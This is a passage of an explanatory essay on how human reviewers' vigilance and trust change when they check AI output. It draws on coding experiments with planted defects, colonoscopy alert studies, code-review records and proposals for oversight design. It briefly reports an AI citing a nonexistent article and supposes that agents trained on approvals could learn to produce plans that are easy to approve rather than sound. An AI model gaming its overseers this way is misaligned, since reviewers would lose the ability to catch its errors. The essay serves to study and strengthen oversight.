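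### Whether airports should extend the limit

Buser and colleagues suggest repeating their trial in remote rooms at other airports and then at ordinary checkpoints. They would support sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if the results are similar. They accept that the hit rate may fall during busy periods but expect little effect on the overall rate, because only 15% of the images in their trial were screened under a high load.

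The overall rate may be the wrong measure, though, because an attacker could choose to travel at the busiest time of day, when the estimated decline is steepest. Airports are also most likely to want longer sessions when they are busy and short of staff. It would be safer to allow longer sessions only when there are few passengers, and to keep the 20-minute limit at busy times. Airports would need to test such a rule with enough test images to detect a fall of a few points, and with covert tests to check that screeners were still finding real threats.

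## People checking the work of AI systems

A baggage screener knows roughly what a gun looks like on an X-ray, but someone checking a program or report written by an AI system may not know what the mistake will look like, or whether there is one. Many organisations depend on this kind of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate them.

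### How the job differs from watching a radar screen

Mackworth's observers watched for one kind of brief event. People reviewing AI output usually have text or code that stays on the screen, so they can read it slowly or go back to it. Control over the pace may protect them from a steep decline in vigilance, as it seems to protect mammogram readers.

The errors, however, vary. A program may use the wrong formula, leave out a case or do something nobody asked for, and each mistake needs a different check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns AI systems that do research, argues that their errors may not resemble human ones. Training on people's feedback also rewards output that looks correct. And AI systems can produce so much work that reviewers feel they have to hurry, even though in theory they control the pace.

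Checking also adds work. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers trying to understand code had a higher workload with an AI assistant than without one. They still had to understand the code, and also had to compare the assistant's explanations with their own.

Some AI mistakes, unlike the signals in the clock test, can escape even an alert reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether an overseer catches an error depends on how detectable the error is and how capable the overseer is.

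### What users say about checking less

For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, eight of them students, about times when they had accepted AI output without examining it carefully.

The users checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time or when they felt confident in the AI. Some did so knowingly, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only later that they were checking less. One became more careful after finding that an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist. The larger study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found a similar pattern among 192 users, who often verified important output but usually accepted answers to everyday questions.

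Interviews can help explain why people check less, but they can't establish that detection declines over time. Nobody counted the errors that these users missed, and people can't report a lapse they never noticed. Someone who says "I check less now" may mean that their attention fades during a long session, that their trust has grown over weeks, or that they have decided checking isn't worth the time.

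### Hidden defects in AI-written code

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used an AI coding agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that the automatic checks caught, and one with a silent defect that they missed. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

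Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. This is the opposite of a vigilance decrement, but it doesn't show that people can stay attentive indefinitely. Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three programs had done, and one participant said the results made them suspect a trap. Practice may have helped too. Reviewers at work seldom get such prompt feedback, so they might not improve in the same way.

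Most of the misses happened even though participants had checked the program. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the required automatic check, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could expose the defect. In one task, the program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. A test would reveal this only if the participant thought to enter a charge and an equal refund together. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix a silent defect, they still rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

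One result suggests that attention can change within minutes. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. A failure may make people careful for a short time, and a single correct program may be enough to relax them again.

This evidence is fragile because only six people contributed to the lower figure. The paper's totals are also inconsistent. It reports elsewhere that participants caught 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the uncounted catch belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate would double to 18%, and the difference would probably no longer be statistically significant.

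### Few experiments measure detection over time

Most experiments that plant errors in AI output report only the overall rate at which people catch them. Very few report whether that rate falls as a session goes on. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. A summary by the medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, and that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

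That is poor performance, but it isn't evidence of a decline. The doctors faced only 80 errors between them, far too few to detect a fall of 10 percentage points during the session.

Studies of medical imaging have a similar limitation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, while inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. These figures show how badly a wrong suggestion can mislead people, but not whether the radiologists got worse between the 11th mammogram and the 50th.

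*Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) reports that people who received AI alerts during a time-critical task developed more accurate beliefs about what was happening from one trial to the next. Practice could explain the improvement, and understanding an alert is different from catching an AI system's mistake.

### AI alerts during colonoscopies

Hospital records offer some evidence about longer periods. During a colonoscopy, a doctor slowly withdraws a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some AI systems mark suspicious spots on the live video, and the doctor judges whether each alert is right. Others monitor how fast the doctor withdraws the camera.

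*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) compared the first three procedures in a doctor's day with later ones across 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the earlier and later parts of each morning and afternoon across 1,780 colonoscopies in Wuhan. The table shows the share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma.

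| Study | AI system | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | None | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | Alerts | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Lu and colleagues | None | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Lu and colleagues | Alerts | 25.3% | 14.7% (not significant) |
| Lu and colleagues | Speed monitoring | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Lu and colleagues | Both | 27.8% | 35.4% (not significant) |

Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors tire of the alerts and stop responding to them, while Lu and colleagues suggest that AI can keep detection from declining over the day. But Lu's group based that conclusion on the combined results for all the AI systems. With alerts alone, detection fell by about ten points in both cities. Detection held steady or rose in the groups with speed monitoring, perhaps because the monitor kept doctors from rushing. This needs a larger test, since the Wuhan alerts group had only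 102 late procedures.

Any decline in these studies could reflect fatigue over the day rather than a vigilance decrement. The early and late patients may also have differed. In Wuhan, 64% of early procedures were for routine screening, compared with 56% of late ones. No one knows how many adenomas the doctors missed.

### Growing trust over months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews made over about seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's record, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% overall, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers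 weren't becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect the code just as thoroughly. The fall in comments only weakly supports that view, because reviewers who found fewer problems in better code would also approve more and comment less. The researchers had no measure of code quality, and developers updated the agents during the study. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up using the same data, found that four measures of the language in the comments, including its technical specificity, stayed flat.

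The records also track experience over weeks and months, so they can't reveal a decline within a session.

### Choosing to check less

Checking less can also be a sensible decision. A check is worth making if:

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds 40% of errors, about the rate for silent defects in the coding experiment. If 10% of outputs contain an error, the check is worthwhile when a missed error would cause more than about two hours of extra work. If the AI improves and only 1% of outputs contain an error, that threshold rises to about 21 hours. People who check less as AI gets better may simply be responding to this change, as the opportunity-cost model predicts.

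Harvard D3 describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés with an AI system whose accuracy they knew. Recruiters whose AI was about 75% accurate spent longer on each application and did better than those whose AI was about 85% accurate. The recruiters with the better AI apparently lost more by relaxing than they gained from its accuracy.

Paying people to stay alert may become expensive. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* also warns that better accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer total mistakes. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

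Sometimes the design makes careful checking impractical. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about AI agents. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so paying closer attention wouldn't help much. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

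Better design can direct people's attention to where it is most useful. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans the AI had tagged as normal and 99 seconds on those that triggered its safety net. The researchers calculated that the AI group would still have had a 16.7% higher cancer detection rate than the control group if no one had read the scans tagged as normal, so spending less time on them looks like a reasonable choice in that programme rather than a lapse.

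### The argument that oversight wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities it requires. Agents produce more material than users can read and ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention. As users hand over more of the thinking, they lose practice in judging the work and approve it less carefully. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than sound.

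The evidence for these steps is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues report no new data. They draw on Bainbridge's work, research on automation complacency (which also appeared in flight simulators), programmers' accounts of how dull the checking is, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. These sources support the claim that people often oversee AI badly and, to some extent, the claim that their skills fade. They are much weaker evidence about how detection changes during a session. Mitchell and colleagues foresee the training loop as a risk but have not observed it.

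They also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through a long series of actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The coding experiment gives some support to both sides, because participants got better at finding defects, but only after someone had shown them their results.

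The paper's proposals could work even if parts of its argument are wrong. They include compulsory breaks, task rotation, regular practice without AI, and asking users to record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output, much as airports use threat image projection, and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of work, and the paper does not test them on people who oversee AI agents.

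People speed up as they learn a task, which complicates a proposal by Mitchell and colleagues to track whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, as a sign of fading attention. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) describes a content moderation experiment in which people took an average of 31.7 seconds to judge the first pair of posts and 13.2 seconds to judge the fifteenth. The researchers attribute the change to growing familiarity with the task.

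### Making oversight a better job

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked what would make people want to do this work well. They ran workshops with 12 people who had graded in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each.

Most participants began by regrading every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some felt bored, tired or useless. One had a better experience looking for students the AI might have failed unfairly, which gave the work a clear purpose.

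The researchers combined these reactions with SMART, a model of work design in which good jobs are stimulating, let people master their tasks, give them autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands. They arrived at 12 considerations for designers. For example, an interface could vary the cases, show borderline ones separately and let people choose how and when to check them. Letting people choose fits Hancock's view that people watch poorly when they have no say in the task. But Faas and colleagues studied people's experiences and ideas, not how many errors they caught, so whether these changes would prevent a decline in vigilance remains untested.

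Some changes might make the work more pleasant but less reliable. Two of the four groups left out the option to accept or reject each grade and gave only a button to finish the whole task. This could discourage people from regrading everything. But mammogram readers had to enter a decision for every woman, which may have helped keep them involved. Without a decision on each item, an employer also can't tell an answer that someone approved from one that nobody read.

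### Matching the design to the cause

People may check less because their vigilance declines during a session, because they come to trust the system more, or because they deliberately choose to, and each cause needs a different remedy. The remedies in the table are mostly inferred from the causes, because researchers have tested few of them on people who check AI output.

| Why people check less | Typical sign | Design changes |
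|---|---|---|
| Attention declines within a session | Detection falls over minutes or hours and recovers after a break | Shorter sessions, breaks and a change of task |
| Trust grows over weeks | Checking falls after a run of good results, and a break doesn't restore it | Up-to-date error rates for each kind of task, feedback on planted errors and a warning when the AI system changes |
| People decide that checking isn't worth it | Checking changes as soon as the stakes, deadline or effort change | Fewer and clearer approval requests, protected time for reviews and rewards for finding errors |

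Trust can also grow quickly, so timing alone won't always identify the cause. The ten correct suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were meant to build trust in a single session. An employer could learn more by planting errors at random points in many sessions over several months and varying when people take breaks. If detection recovers after a break, fading attention is the likelier cause. If it recovers only after people learn that the AI has made mistakes, they had probably come to trust it too much. The employer would also need to count how often reviewers reject correct work, since people who expect planted errors may see mistakes where there are none.

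Before work used in such a test goes out, someone has to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed. The planted errors also have to vary, or reviewers will learn to spot them without getting any better at finding the AI system's own mistakes.
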